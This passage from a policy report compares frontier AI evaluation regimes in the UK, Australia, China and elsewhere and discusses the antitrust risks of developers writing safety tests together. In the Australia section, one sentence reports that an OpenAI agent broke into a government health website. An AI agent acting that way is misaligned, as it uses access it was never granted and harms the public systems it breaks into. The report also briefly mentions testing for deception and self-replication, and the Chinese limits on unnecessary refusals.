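The episode shows how one government's tests can displace another's even when the two agree on method. If US authorities take the full month before release, AISI may have only a few days left, too few for lengthy agent tests. AISI could accept the US results, but if the tests were classified, it wouldn't see much of the evidence. A parliamentary committee has called for AISI to have a basis in law, which would help with developers operating in the UK, but British law couldn't stop the White House from asking an American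 company to wait.

AISI is also trying to influence what developers do before they submit a model. On 12 October it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, a plan to identify the practices that developers most urgently need and to work on them with industry. AISI also has agreements with Australia and Germany, which could spread common methods among countries that lack leading developers and would gain most from sharing the work.

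### Australia and the Paris call

On 10 November the Australian government announced legislation that would require any frontier AI company operating in the country to allow independent evaluation of its models. A new regulator would enforce the rules with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The announcement came after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website.

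The Australian government has not yet said which models the law will cover, what an evaluation must include or who may carry it out. Australia could write its own protocol, but developers might delay releases there if it were expensive to follow. It could instead accept evaluations that meet NAAIMES guidance, or UK AISI's results. Accepting either would cost developers little and give other medium-sized countries an example to follow. Companies will also have to respond to updated standards, so the government could adopt a shared protocol later without rewriting the law.

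The "Paris call for AI safety and security" covers more countries but creates no enforceable duties. Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed it with ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. According to BetaKit, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, and the signatories would develop and follow common technical standards. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

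Companies can infer the direction of government policy from a declaration like this, and in Katz and Shapiro's model expectations alone can decide which standard wins. But the signatories would need to name a protocol for that to happen, because a promise to follow common standards "once they exist" gives a developer no reason to choose one protocol over another today.

### What Chinese standards test

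China has gone further than the EU or US in writing exact numbers into a test, mostly for risks that Western frontier evaluations don't cover. Providers of many public generative AI services must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. In February 2024 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which explains how to do the assessment. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

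The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, infringements of people's rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions and draw at least 1,000 of them for a test. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

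The requirements also cover refusals. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions tested from a bank of at least 500 that it should decline to answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of those tested from another bank of at least 500 that it should answer. This second limit prevents a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything. By contrast, participants in the international joint tests had to decide for themselves how to count an unnecessary refusal.

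A sample of 1,000 answers is fairly precise: if 90% are acceptable, the 95% confidence interval is about two percentage points either side. But each provider can write its own questions, so a model tested on easy questions could score 96% while a safer model scores 91% on harder ones. China has therefore agreed on scoring and a pass mark, but not on tasks. The Western evaluators who share ExploitBench have done almost the reverse, using the same tasks but applying different thresholds.

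Chinese organisations also work on the dangers that dominate Western frontier evaluations. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, revised in September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about weapons, but it is a general framework rather than a detailed test. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a frontier risk framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that developers should not cross. The laboratory has tested models for cyber-attacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research.

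These categories overlap considerably with the four in the EU's Code of Practice. GCSP's article, an opinion piece, also argues that the major powers are converging on the same short list of catastrophic risks and on testing before release. The evidence for convergence is stronger for the list than for the tests. A Chinese laboratory and a US institute can both test for "biological risk" while one asks written questions and the other measures whether novices succeed at hands-on lab work.

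The most recent attempt at a common view, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), sorts the risks differently, into five groups: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, effects on society, and catastrophic and existential risks. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the project for the World Internet Conference, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, the British Standards Institution and others. The report treats the first three groups as the most immediate concerns and catastrophic risks as potentially far-reaching but poorly understood. It also recommends coordinating safety evaluations so that results are comparable. It doesn't represent any government's position, but it shows that Chinese companies and Western experts can at least agree on that aim.

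The measures also differ in who chooses the test and who decides whether a model passes:

| Measure | Legal force | Who chooses the tests | Who judges the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Mostly the developer | The developer, with Commission supervision |
| US executive order | Voluntary | US security agencies | The NSA director, who decides whether a model is "covered" |
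| White House accord | Voluntary | Each company or its auditor | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Binding if passed | Each licensed verifier, above a federal minimum | The verifier; the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | The developer | The developer |
| Australia's plan | Binding if passed | Undecided | Undecided |
| China's 2024 requirements | Used in compulsory registration | The provider, within detailed rules | The provider or an outside assessor, using fixed pass marks; the authorities review the registration |

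A developer could comply with several of these at once, so it may not need to build separate models. But because these differ, its results under one will often be of little help in predicting its results under another.

### When competitors may write standards together

Standard-setting involves competitors agreeing on something that affects their products, which antitrust law normally makes companies careful about doing. US courts condemn agreements to fix prices or divide markets almost automatically, but they usually judge standard-setting under the *rule of reason*, weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. An agreement between developers to use the same cyber test would probably be legal in most circumstances, because it would give customers better information without limiting what anyone sells.

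Companies can break antitrust law when they use a standard to exclude a rival. In 1980 makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited people to join a US fire safety association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic pipes. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The US Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the companies could not escape antitrust liability by presenting their campaign as lobbying, even though many governments adopted the association's code as law. If a frontier developer filled a committee with allies to set a test that open-weight models would fail, it could face a similar claim.

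A 2004 US law limits the antitrust liability of standards organisations that notify the authorities of their work. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason and can award only actual damages instead of triple damages. To qualify, an organisation needs open and balanced procedures, including a right of appeal. SAFA would therefore have to open its process well beyond its three founders. The founders would still risk triple damages, because the law does not protect the companies taking part.

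The European Commission's guidelines take a similar approach. An agreement on standards normally raises no competition problem if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and access to it is on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. A voluntary test fits the condition that nobody has to follow the standard better than an agreement among developers not to release any model that fails, and such an agreement would need a closer look at its effects.

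The legal risk rises as an agreement moves from measuring models to restricting them. Three developers that agree to publish comparable results still compete over how quickly to release. If they agree to wait a month after every test before releasing, each faces less competition from the others, and customers wait longer for new products. An agreement to slow development altogether looks most like a conventional cartel, whatever its motive.

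### The waiver request and the subscribers' lawsuit

This is why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver in a September essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed that the leading developers use the waiver to coordinate on common safety standards. He also called for coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed his call for a slowdown.

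Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned of "moat digging" in response to this request. His concern applies more strongly to a slowdown than to a common test. A waiver that covered only the exchange of test methods and safety results, and let outsiders join, would give the leaders little chance to shield themselves from competition. It might also be largely unnecessary, because the rule of reason already leaves room for such work.

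Ferguson is also a vice chair of the White House task force that met the accord's signatories in December. So the government was asking the six companies to set standards together while one of its main antitrust enforcers warned about coordination. The companies can't treat the invitation as permission, because in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' argument that officials' knowledge of their price-fixing protected them from liability.

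Private lawsuits are a separate risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They alleged that the companies' leaders, by publicly supporting a slowdown, had entered an illegal agreement among competitors. US law requires evidence that the companies actually agreed. Similar behaviour alone is not enough, because executives who publicly support the same idea may each have reached that view independently.

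The case is about a slowdown, so even a win for the subscribers would not make shared evaluations illegal. But it could make developers more cautious about meeting to discuss evaluations. A company's lawyers might approve of comparing scoring methods but object to discussing what result should delay a release. That would push SAFA towards common reporting rather than common thresholds.

OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating more limited cooperation, in which each would test the other's commercially available models. Fladgate reports that both would promise not to retain the other's data. Each company would learn little about its rival's plans from models already on the market, but the two could still find where their methods disagree, as the government institutes did in 2024.

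Developers could also ask the authorities for an opinion before they start. The US Department of Justice reviews proposed business conduct and states whether it currently intends to challenge it. In 2015 it reviewed the IEEE's new patent rules and raised no objection, but in 2020, under a different administration, it issued a much more critical supplementary letter. A favorable letter could help SAFA's founders begin work on a common protocol, but they couldn't count on the next administration to take the same view.
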